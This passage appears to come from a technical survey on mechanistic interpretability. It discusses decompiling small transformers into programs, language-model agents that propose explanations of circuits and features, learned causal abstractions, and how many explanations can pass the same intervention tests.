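Other programs are less familiar. To sort a list of numbers, one network attends from the number it has just written to those slightly larger, with the most weight on the nearest. When sorting 10, 15, 4, 9, for example, it attends mainly to 10 after writing 9. The MLP layer then picks the strongest candidate. None of the main operations in this program matched a primitive, so the researchers had to interpret them from the matrix and examples.

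A network for parentheses nested at most four deep works with proportions, as Redwood Research's network did. It allows a closing parenthesis if the share of "(" is larger than the share of ")", and allows the string to end if the two are equal. The limit on depth is harder to express as a proportion, because one extra "(" makes up a smaller share of a longer string. The network solves this by using the marker at the start, which occurs exactly once, as a unit of measurement. It allows another "(" only if

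$$\text{share of "("} - \text{share of ")"} < 4 \times \text{share of the marker}$$

After "((()", for example, the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The difference is 2/5, which is less than 4/5, so the network allows another "(".

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. A *formal language* is a set of strings that follow some rule, and the network had to indicate which symbols could come next. The training inputs had up to 50 tokens. A network counted as length-generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Here are the results for the network that generalised best on each task:

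| | Length-generalising | Of these, decompiled | Not length-generalising | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks in the right half are parity, addition, and copying strings with repeated tokens. None of them has a C-RASP program, which fits the length-generalisation conjecture. Huang and colleagues call their results "the most direct evidence so far" that transformers learn short programs.

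Some of the nine formal languages are very easy. For the language of strings of only 1s, the extracted program gives the same output at every position without looking at the input. For two others, the program only looks up which symbols may follow the current one. These cases count as successes, but they hardly test whether transformers learn algorithms.

Decompilation failed for five formal languages even though the networks generalised to longer strings. The networks for all five depended on ordinary layer normalisation. One of these languages has no C-RASP program, so the network's perfect score is more surprising than the failed decompilation. Huang and colleagues suggest that their random test strings were too easy to expose the network's mistakes. Another is the language of parentheses nested at most three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, so the failure probably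 comes from that particular network rather than the language.

### Does the network run the extracted program?

Matching outputs would be weak evidence by itself, since almost any correct program would match a network that is almost always right. Two facts provide stronger evidence: each program started as an exact rewriting of the weights, and pruning intervened on the network itself. Even so, the constants that replace the closed connections were trained to make the remaining parts work well. Those parts are *sufficient* for the behaviour, but the intact network may also use some of the parts that the software removed, for example as a second way to reach the same answer.

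The library of primitives is another reason for caution, because the researchers filled it with operations they expected to need. It includes the two matrices required for induction, and its "every third position" operation matches a task in which the network has to find the more frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings. Such a library could make a messy mechanism look like a textbook one. However, primitives make up only 34% of select operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores and 19% of MLP operations in the published programs. Huang and colleagues also show the copying network's matrices simplified without the library. The same diagonal patterns are visible, so the library didn't create them.

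Replacement sometimes makes a program less faithful. Match accuracy stayed at 95% on average, but it fell for two networks. It went from 92% to 80% for one that handles interleaved strings, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts from one number to another. The readable versions of these two programs no longer meet the researchers' threshold. Even a program that meets it may give a different answer from the network on one input in ten.

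Networks trained on the same task can also yield different programs. For each of the eight tasks, the team trained ten networks that were identical except for their random seeds:

| Task | Length-generalising | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
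| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Counting between two numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Huang and colleagues describe the different programs as often similar in practice, but in one case they extracted two clearly different programs from the same network at two points in its training. The task was to copy strings in which tokens may repeat but no pair of neighbours does, such as "abacb". If the network has written "aba", it has to find where "ba" occurs in the original and write the letter that follows, "c". After 3,300 training steps, the network did this with two separate comparisons. One gave high scores to positions directly after an "a" and the other to positions two places after a "b", and only the position of "c" scored high on both. Later in training, an MLP layer combined the current token and the two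 before it into a single variable with an entry for every possible sequence of three, and the next layer searched for a match among those. The network was almost perfect on long strings at both points.

Some of the variation comes from the extraction itself. Ten of 21 networks gave the same program with every pruning setting that reached 90% match accuracy. For most of the others, the alternatives were longer or shorter versions of the published program, which is less worrying than a conflict between algorithms.

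The table also shows that the link between generalisation and decompilation is strong but not perfect, although the main results for algorithmic tasks suggest a perfect match. Two networks for interleaved strings yielded programs although neither generalised, and three of the networks that copy strings without repeated pairs generalised but didn't yield programs.

A failed decompilation is harder to interpret than a successful one. Huang and colleagues take failure as evidence that the network probably relies on something more complicated than a short program. But they measured agreement on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a network that breaks down after 50 makes erratic mistakes that no short program is likely to reproduce. They therefore repeated the first stage of pruning with shorter inputs on six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100. Three could now be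 simplified as decompilation requires. The other three, once their rescaling was made constant, still matched almost none of their original outputs, even on inputs they had handled perfectly. These three networks may use complicated methods, or they may use layer normalisation in a way that D-RASP can't express.

All of these networks are small, with at most four layers, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a short RASP program, given the variety of its training data. But they consider it possible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, because induction heads occur in real language models and do essentially what the copying program does.

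### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to restrict the network during training so that its weights are certain to correspond to a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) does this with a modified transformer. Each head writes its result to its own place, much as in a compiled transformer, instead of adding it to everything else. During training, each choice, such as which variable a head reads, is a blend of several options, because gradient descent works by changing quantities gradually. After training, software replaces each blend with a single option and converts the network to Python. The researchers could then use ordinary code-analysis tools to find which parts of the program solve each subproblem and to trace errors.

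Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal in *Weights to Code* with their Discrete Transformer, which also restricts the network to discrete choices. There is little doubt that the extracted program describes such a network, since the software derives it directly from the network. It is less certain that an ordinary transformer would have learned the same program. For someone studying an ordinary network, the program is therefore a candidate, with the advantage that gradient descent has already found it once.

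### Learning to translate weights into code

Researchers can also use compiled transformers to train a second network that takes weights as input and outputs the program they implement. Tracr compiles RASP programs into weights, so it can generate as many training pairs as needed. Baker (2023), Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), and Langosco and colleagues (2024) worked on recovering programs from Tracr's networks.

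The second network learns from compiled weights, which are much cleaner than ordinarily trained ones. Huang and colleagues cite this as the main difference from their own method, which works on networks not built to mirror a program. A translator that succeeds on compiled networks may therefore fail on a normally trained one.

### Searching for a program without the weights

One can also skip the network. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, search for C-RASP programs that fit a set of example strings, each labelled as belonging to a language or not. They fix the number of rules and the largest constant the program may contain, and then proceed by trial and error:

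1. Start with any program of the right shape.
2. Change one rule at random, for instance by swapping "and" for "or" or counting a different letter.
3. Give the new program a penalty for each wrongly labelled string, with smaller penalties for length and for unused rules.
4. Keep the change if the penalty falls or stays the same. If it rises, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
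5. Repeat up to 100,000 times.

The search uses *simulated annealing*, occasionally accepting a worse program, which helps it leave dead ends. It used 800 of the 1,000 strings for each language, and for 13 of 18 languages it found a program that was right on all 1,000. The searches took about 1 to 90 seconds. For four languages that C-RASP can't express, including parity, the best programs were right on only 76% to 83% of the strings used in the search.

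Jiang and colleagues also built a checker that compares two C-RASP programs on every possible input. If the programs differ, the checker can produce a string on which they disagree, and the search can use this string as a new example. The general problem is undecidable, so no checker can settle every case, but theirs confirmed that a newly found program was equivalent to a known one for 15 of the 18 languages. Such a checker could help someone with several candidate programs for a network find out which ones ordinary inputs can tell apart.

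A search over labelled strings can't provide evidence about a network's intermediate steps. For strings made up of an even number of a's, Jiang and colleagues list a program that checks whether the last position number indicates an even length and whether any other letter has occurred. In the program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a transformer for the same language, one head looks up the position number of the start marker, and the MLP layer compares it with the current one. The network needs this extra step because its training shifted all the position numbers by a random amount, so the current number alone doesn't show the string's length.

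## Candidates proposed by language models and by learned causal models

Decompilation produces candidates directly from weights, but so far only for small networks trained on a single task. For larger networks, researchers have tried two alternatives to having a person propose the candidate. One is to use a language model, whose training data include a lot of code and many interpretability papers. The other is to use a statistical method that learns a causal model from the network's activations, without starting from a proposed candidate.

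### Programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a language model to write Python programs that imitate attention heads. Each program receives only the text of a sentence and has to predict the head's attention pattern, meaning how much weight each token gives to every other token. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models: BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a Llama model with 3 billion. The procedure has seven steps:

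1. Run the network on simple children's stories and record the head's attention patterns.
2. Filter out all but the strongest weights and list them as text, for example that "said" gives 97% of its attention to itself.
3. Prompt Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, with this list and ask for a Python function that reproduces the pattern. The function may use standard software for analysing grammar.
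4. Score the function by how well its predictions overlap with the real patterns. A function that doesn't run scores zero.
5. Show Claude the sentences on which the function did best and worst, ask for one revision, and keep the better version.
6. Try the programs written for other heads as well, and choose the one with the highest score.
7. Insert the chosen program's pattern into the network in place of the head's own, and measure how much worse the network gets.

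The whole library of programs cost about $150. With A for the real attention weights and Â for the program's, the overlap score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

Each token's weights add up to one, so a program that puts a share m of the attention in the right place scores m/(2 − m). If m is 0.9, the score is 0.82.

The best program for each head had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama, so roughly 82%, 85% and 88% of the program's attention matched the head's. An appendix gives lower averages of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT's heads were much harder to imitate, possibly because its tokens can attend in both directions.

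Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads with programs, starting with the best-fitting ones. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Using programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token, raised it by more than 1,000% with only 5% to 10% of the heads replaced. Setting the heads' output to zero raised perplexity less than the wrong programs did. In GPT-2 and Llama, it raised perplexity more than the right programs did at every proportion of heads tested, but in TinyLlama there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or set to zero.

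Comparing the programs with zeroed heads is more informative than comparing them with wrong programs, which aren't hard to beat because they make a head send misleading information. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, which often means they do nothing. Removing such a head, or replacing it with almost any program that also does nothing, has little effect. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the first heads they replaced in TinyLlama were mostly of this kind. On question-answering tests, the models still performed reasonably well with programs in 30% to 40% of their heads. But they did about as well when the researchers deleted the same heads instead, up to about half of them in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama.

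Even a perfect program of this type predicts only where a head attends, while the original weights still determine what information the head copies from there.

### Programs that fit other heads better

For 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads and 703 of TinyLlama's 704, a program written for another head fitted better than the one Claude had written for the head itself. The programs written for each head had an average overlap of 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. Choosing from the whole library raised these averages by 15 and 39 percentage points, respectively.

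This is partly to be expected, because each program competes with hundreds of others, many of them probably similar to it. Even so, if Claude's 704 programs for TinyLlama had been assigned to the heads at random, about one head would have received its best program, and one did. In GPT-2, six heads did. Claude evidently supplied a useful collection of common attention patterns, but matching them to heads was mostly done by the scoring step.

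This doesn't count against a program that fits, since a candidate's origin doesn't affect whether it is correct. It does suggest that a good fit is weak evidence about a head's purpose. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and uses the remaining 10% to find the subject of a verb. The program "attend to the first token" would score 82%, above the average for all of these models, but would miss finding the subject, which is the only part that matters. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are simple, and that heads with the same program type can behave differently on some tokens.

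### Agents that explain circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE, a language model agent that can write and run code and choose its next step from the results. HyVE receives a circuit that someone has already isolated and has to explain what each part does and what the whole circuit computes. Researchers usually rely on intuition for this step.

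To have correct answers for comparison, Khan and colleagues used 84 of the InterpBench networks, which Gupta and colleagues had trained to follow known RASP programs. The circuits have 163 parts in total. HyVE sees five examples of inputs and outputs but no description of the task, and works on one part at a time:

1. *Observe*: plan and run code that examines the part's attention patterns or activations.
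2. *Hypothesise*: state briefly what the part does.
3. *Test*: plan and run an intervention whose result could refute the hypothesis.
4. *Revise*: if the result refutes the hypothesis, propose another, up to three in total.

At the end, HyVE assigns each part one of five general roles and describes the task. One of the networks computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". HyVE measured a difference in the size of the first MLP layer's output between "x" and other tokens, and its hypothesis was that the layer detects "x". Its proposed test was to swap the layer's activations between an "x" and another token in both directions. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output should change as if the tokens themselves had changed.

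Two language models graded the written descriptions, and the lower grade counted. Human graders largely agreed with them on a sample. People also rated the test plans for 17 of the parts:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts given the correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
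| Tasks identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The first row makes the agents look better than they were, because 72 of the 163 parts have the same role and an agent that always named that role would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a stricter test, and none of the models did very well on them. All four models are well behind the best ones available now, so the exact figures matter less than where the agents failed.

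The three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most failures came during testing. One agent proposed that an MLP layer recognises spam by combining information from earlier tokens. It planned to disable a neuron, among other changes, and look for a drop in performance. A drop would indicate that the layer matters, but not that it combines information. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, so many hypotheses remained unresolved.

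An agent can also reach a correct description without studying the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, in 77% of cases, but intervened on only 15 of the networks. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. When the researchers removed the testing stage from HyVE, the share of parts that the three stronger models assigned the correct role fell by only 4 to 7 percentage points, so most of their score on roles came from the first guess.

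Testing seems to matter more in a real language model. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on ten parts of Llama-3-8B that earlier researchers had linked to adding three numbers. Some of these parts carry information about the answer but have little effect on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight parts correctly and two partially, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partially. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions for the small networks, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it mistook activations that correlated with the answer for causes of it.

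### Labels for single features

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which explains a smaller unit, usually a single feature from a sparse autoencoder. The common way to label a feature is to show a language model the texts that activate it most and ask what they have in common. InterpAgent treats this label as a first hypothesis. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the network, scores the label on seven measures, and revises it to improve the lowest scores.

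One feature in Google's Gemma-2 was originally labeled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". All four revised labels added that the text is in informal French. If several labels with different meanings do equally well, InterpAgent reports that the feature probably has more than one meaning.

A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present this as a consistent improvement over labelling in one step, but up to four revised labels competed with one original. With four revisions, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance if all five labels were equally good. Gemini and Claude were close to that rate, and GPT-4o mini was below it. The French example suggests that revision can add an important detail, but the win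 rates don't establish that it usually does.

Even an accurate label is only a candidate for one variable. To turn labels into an algorithm, someone would still have to work out how the network computes each feature from earlier ones and how later layers use it.

### Learning the causal model from activations

All these agents propose ideas in words or code, so they are limited to what a language model can express that way. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) instead learn the causal model from measurements of the network. They give the example of a network that predicts how proteins fold, where nobody knows the algorithm well enough to write down a candidate.

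Their method assumes that neurons influence one another through a small number of intermediate quantities, called *factors*. Let A be a grid with a 1 wherever an earlier neuron i affects a later neuron j. If all influence passes through m factors, two much narrower grids are enough to reconstruct A. Q records which neurons feed each factor, and R records which neurons each factor affects:

$$A_{ij} = \bigvee_{k=1}^{m}\left(Q_{ik} \wedge R_{jk}\right)$$

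Neuron i affects neuron j if at least one factor connects them. This *low-rank* assumption is useful only if m is much smaller than the number of neurons.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 feed factor S, which affects neurons 4 and 5. Neurons 2 and 3 feed factor T, which affects neurons 5 and 6. The grid is then:

| | Affects 4 | Affects 5 | Affects 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
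| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 feeds only S, so its row shows exactly which neurons S affects. Neuron 4 depends only on S, so its column shows which neurons feed S. Neurons 3 and 6 do the same for T. Saulus and colleagues call such neurons *anchors*. We can identify them from the grid alone, because no other row or column fits inside theirs. Neuron 2 is not an anchor for what S or T affects, because its row contains the rows of both neuron 1 and neuron 3.

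They proved three main results about networks with this structure:

- The model made up of the factors alone is a causal abstraction of the model made up of the neurons, for interventions that set neurons to fixed values.
- If every factor has an anchor among the neurons that feed it and another among those it affects, only one set of factors fits the grid, apart from the order in which one lists them.
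- If each factor is a weighted sum of neurons, its values are also determined, except for their scale and starting point. In general, one could recode a factor's values in any reversible way and the neurons would behave the same.

The proofs depend on assumptions that a trained network may not meet. In most networks, nearly every neuron influences every neuron in the next layer at least slightly, so the structure can only hold approximately. The researcher must also know the number of factors in advance. In tests on artificial data, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when the relationships were at least partly linear, and 0.63 when they weren't.

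Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. A person would check whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The method reduced each network's 96 neurons to three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. The match with divisibility by 3 was only 0.32, on a measure that also counts non-linear relationships. For comparison, the values for divisibility by unrelated numbers such as 5, 7 and 11 were at most 0.14.

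These unrelated numbers are a weak baseline, and a factor that holds only the network's final answer is a stricter one. For input numbers chosen at random, such a factor would have a correlation of 0.45 with being even and 0.63 with being divisible by 3. The 0.80 for evenness is therefore good evidence that these networks represent evenness separately, but the 0.32 for divisibility by 3 is no evidence of a separate check. Saulus and colleagues mention that the networks might use a shortcut that works only up to a million. They leave it to future work to test whether changing the learned factors changes the output as predicted.

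The method returns a graph that shows which neurons feed each factor and which neurons it affects, along with the learned functions that connect them. The graph shows the order of the steps but not what they mean, because the factors have no names and the functions can be small neural networks. To interpret the factors, the researchers compared them with quantities they had thought of beforehand. If a factor matched none of these, its meaning would remain unknown.

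### Pruning as a search for abstractions

Engineers usually prune a network to make it smaller and faster. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* that a pruned network is also a causal model with fewer variables than the original. A method that decides which neurons to remove can therefore also be used to search for a causal abstraction.

To remove a neuron, the method replaces it with a constant or with a weighted sum of the remaining neurons. For example, if a neuron's average activation is 2 and it feeds a neuron in the next layer with a weight of 3, the method can delete the first neuron and add 6 to the second neuron's bias. Each remaining neuron corresponds to itself in the original network, so there is no alignment map to learn, and a high IIA can't be the result of an overly flexible map.

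To choose which neurons to remove, Asiaee estimates how much replacing each one with its average would change the network's output:

$$\text{score}_j = \text{Var}(a_j)\,\lVert W_j\rVert^2$$

Here Var(a_j) is the variance of the neuron's activation, and W_j contains its outgoing weights. A neuron with a variance of 4 and a single outgoing weight of 0.1 scores 0.04. One with a variance of 0.25 and a weight of 2 scores 1, so the method removes the first. An existing pruning method that uses only variance would remove the second.

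Multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also changes its variance, but leaves the network's outputs the same. When Asiaee rescaled neurons this way, the new score always selected the same neurons as before. The variance method's selections before and after rescaling overlapped about as much as two random sets would.

Asiaee then measured how often the original and the pruned network gave the same answer after matching swaps. Both networks classify images:

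| Share of neurons kept in the pruned layer | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 10 types of image | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| The same network, keeping random neurons | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Larger network, 100 types of image | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The method does better than random choice, but the match becomes poor long before the result is small enough to read. In the small network, keeping a quarter of the layer still leaves 64 variables, and the answers agree less than half the time.

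A network whose formula is known allows a more direct test of readability. Asiaee trained one to compute "either (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ or x₄), but not both". A person could write this with three variables, one for each part in parentheses and one for the answer. When the pruned layer kept 32 of its 64 neurons, the IIA was 0.93, and when it kept 16, the IIA was 0.81. The paper says that the method recovered the structure of the formula, but it reports only accuracy and agreement after swaps, which don't show that any remaining neuron stands for "x₁ and x₂". The method returns a smaller network, which someone would still have to interpret.

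### Recovering operations from unlabelled activations

In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) get closer to steps a person could read. They look for *operations*, identified by how one state of the network turns into the next, regardless of which heads or layers are involved.

The researchers first used compiled transformers with 12 unlabelled operations, such as reversing a sequence or shifting it by two places. For each of the 66 possible pairs, they fitted one rule to both operations and then a separate rule to each. If the shared rule predicted as well as the separate rules, they concluded that the operations were the same. This was correct for all 66 pairs. Comparing the attention heads the operations used gave the right answer for only 33 pairs, because the same operation can run in different places.

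One experiment on language models used questions about a table of people, such as the job of the first person or the city of the last. The method received eight activation states in random order, one for each pairing of two people with four facts. It tried all 840 ways of arranging them in a 2 × 4 grid and chose the one in which moving along a row or column had the most consistent effect. In the Qwen model, the chosen arrangement placed all eight states correctly.

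To help determine what the states mean, Chen and colleagues then took the activations from a question about one person's job and inserted them into a question that used a different table and asked for another person's city. Qwen and Gemma always answered with the first person's city, as given in the second table, and Llama did so 83% of the time. The activations therefore indicate which person to look up, but not the answer or the type of fact. This supports an algorithm with two readable steps, SELECT a person and then LOAD the requested fact.

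However, the researchers had designed the task as a two-step program and given the method the shape of the grid. The method matched activations to parts of that program, which is easier than finding the program.

### New candidates or familiar ones

Language models make it easy to generate many candidates, but their training data include the published explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that researchers had already explained. Its explanations often matched the published ones. But Claude could also list the attention heads in GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences about John and Mary, and say what each one does, without running any experiments. For another circuit, it showed no sign of knowing the published algorithm but guessed something very similar. Haklay and colleagues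 note that researchers have studied only a few behaviours in this much detail, so there are few plausible explanations to guess from.

The agent didn't rely on memory alone. Its explanations of the John and Mary circuit became much worse when the researchers added enough noise to the experimental results, so it must have been using those results. An agent that mostly proposes familiar explanations can still help find where they fail. Earlier researchers had reported that one head in a small model called Pythia attends to the previous token, but the agent didn't consistently find this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

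A language model's instructions can also narrow its proposals. Hayes and colleagues told Claude to look for patterns based on position (such as attending to the first or previous token), patterns based on grammar, and mixtures of the two. Most of the heads in Llama then matched a small number of recurring programs. This could mean that most heads really are simple, or that the library lacked more unusual programs. The overlap was below 60% for a substantial share of heads, which suggests that at least some needed a different kind of program.

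Learned causal models don't have this bias towards published ideas, and one of their factors could in principle represent something nobody had considered. But researchers have so far interpreted the factors by comparing them with familiar quantities. Automation has therefore increased the number of candidates much more than the variety of ideas behind them.

Another approach is to specify less of the candidate algorithm. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes that the usual test checks only the answer the algorithm gives after an intervention, not the steps that lead to it. For a multiple-choice question, a full algorithm would find the option that matches the question, record its position and output the label there. The paper suggests writing down only the possible answers and a rule for which one to expect. This takes less imagination, but it leaves most of the algorithm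 unspecified.

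## How many different programs pass the same tests

A longer list of candidates increases the chance that one of them is right, but several may also pass the same tests. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the data are compatible with only one value of it. Méloux and colleagues likewise call an explanation of a neural network identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen criteria. To find out whether this ever happens, they trained networks so small that they could try nearly every possible explanation.

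### Two formulas for one truth table

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are many ways to write XOR using "and", "or" and "not". Here are two:

- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

Both are correct for all four inputs, but they compute different things on the way:

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | XOR |
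|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No two of the four middle columns are the same, so a swap can distinguish between them. Suppose the base input is (1, 1) and the source is (1, 0). If a group of neurons holds "a or b", which is true for both inputs, swapping its activations leaves the output at 0. If the group holds "a and not b", its value changes from 0 to 1, and so does the output. The same group can't satisfy both predictions, so two formulas this different can both have a perfect IIA in one network only if their variables are in different places.

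### Trying every explanation

The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in both orders of work.

The algorithm-first search tried to match the variables of two candidate formulas with every possible group of neurons. Both formulas had a perfect IIA. Discarding redundant matches left 159 different ways to place the formulas' variables in the network.

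For the circuit-first search, they removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that every neuron's value followed from the values of the neurons feeding it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid labelings, for a total of 45,543.

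One neuron can be several different gates because its activation is a number, and someone has to decide which numbers count as true. In a second XOR network, one neuron has its highest activation when both inputs are 0, a lower one when a single input is 1, and its lowest when both are 1. The neuron computes "not both" if everything above −0.003 counts as true, and "neither" if the boundary is at 0.321.

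This neuron arguably registers how many inputs are 1, which would make both gates incomplete descriptions of it. The study allowed only true-or-false variables, which excludes such a count, so some of the 45,543 interpretations are probably different simplifications of the same computation. The circuit-first criterion is also fairly weak, because it requires the labels to be consistent with each other but doesn't test them by swapping activations.

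The algorithm-first search was much more selective. For the second network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and found that only four had a perfect IIA. Two of these were:

- not (a and b) and (a or b)
- not ((a and b) or not (a or b))

These two formulas use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation means true or false. The other two formulas add a redundant step. None of the four computes "a and not b". In this network, the test therefore identified a family of closely related formulas but couldn't single out one. It is less certain which neuron holds "a or b", because either of two neurons in the first layer could.

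This example suggests that counting the surviving explanations can overestimate how much is still unknown. In a larger set of networks trained on a single gate, an average of 2.7 formulas passed, each in about three different places. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of circuit interpretations.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches while varying the size of the two hidden layers. These are the median numbers of explanations, leaving out networks for which a search found none:

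| Neurons in each hidden layer | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first: interpretations of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm-first: placements with a perfect IIA | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The real circuit-first numbers must be higher, because the researchers searched only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

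Training networks on more tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates trained at once rose from one to four, but didn't change significantly between four and six. The researchers had expected a decrease, because a network with more tasks should have less spare capacity for each.

The researchers suspected that some explanations passed because the networks computed their gates imperfectly, so they trained the networks longer, until the error was much smaller. This modestly reduced the number of formulas that passed but not the number of places per formula. Some untrained networks with random weights happened to compute a gate, and these also had several explanations.

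To test a more realistic case, the team trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons, then three layers of three neurons each, and an output. They searched the small layers separately and found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. The full classifier must have at least as many, since each of these circuits can be combined with the two large layers.

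Méloux and colleagues conclude that the problem doesn't seem to disappear at larger scale. But their experiment is a weak test of scale, because the part of the network they searched was about as small as the XOR network. That part received activations computed from real images, so the experiment does show that the result isn't limited to inputs of zeros and ones.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

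All these results come from a strict kind of alignment map, in which each variable corresponds to a group of whole neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows rotations of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every network then matches every algorithm for its task perfectly, provided that five conditions hold:

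- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts and digital images.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

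These conditions are fairly mild. For example, the researchers proved that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly meets the second one, if we ignore numerical rounding.

The network that adds a, b and c can illustrate the proof. With the base input (1, 2, 4) and the source (5, 3, 1), the candidate that starts with a + b predicts 12 after the swap, and the one that starts with b + c predicts 5. A suitable map can make either candidate succeed:

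1. Different inputs produce different activations, so the activations reveal the complete input. From the input, one can work out the value of any variable in any algorithm.
2. The map turns the activations into a new list of numbers, each of which is a code for the complete input. One number plays the role of the candidate's variable.
3. The swap replaces this number. It is now the code for (5, 3, 1), while the other numbers are still the code for (1, 2, 4). An ordinary run never produces such a mixed list.
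4. Before the network can continue, the map has to turn the mixed list back into activations. Because mixed lists don't occur in ordinary runs, whoever designs the map is free to decide which activations they become. For the candidate a + b, the designer chooses activations that lead the network to answer 12. For b + c, the designer chooses activations that lead to 5.

The same construction works for every pair of inputs and, layer by layer, for algorithms with many variables. The map stays reversible because there are infinitely many activations for each answer, so no two lists have to share one. Both candidates reach an IIA of 100% on the same network because the designer has built each candidate's predictions into the map.

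### Perfect scores in untrained models

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made of reversible neural networks. Their language task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

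The researchers tested this candidate on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map, its IIA was nearly perfect throughout training. Models of all sizes had a perfect IIA even with random weights. The candidate could also be matched to the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though the match was worse after training than before.

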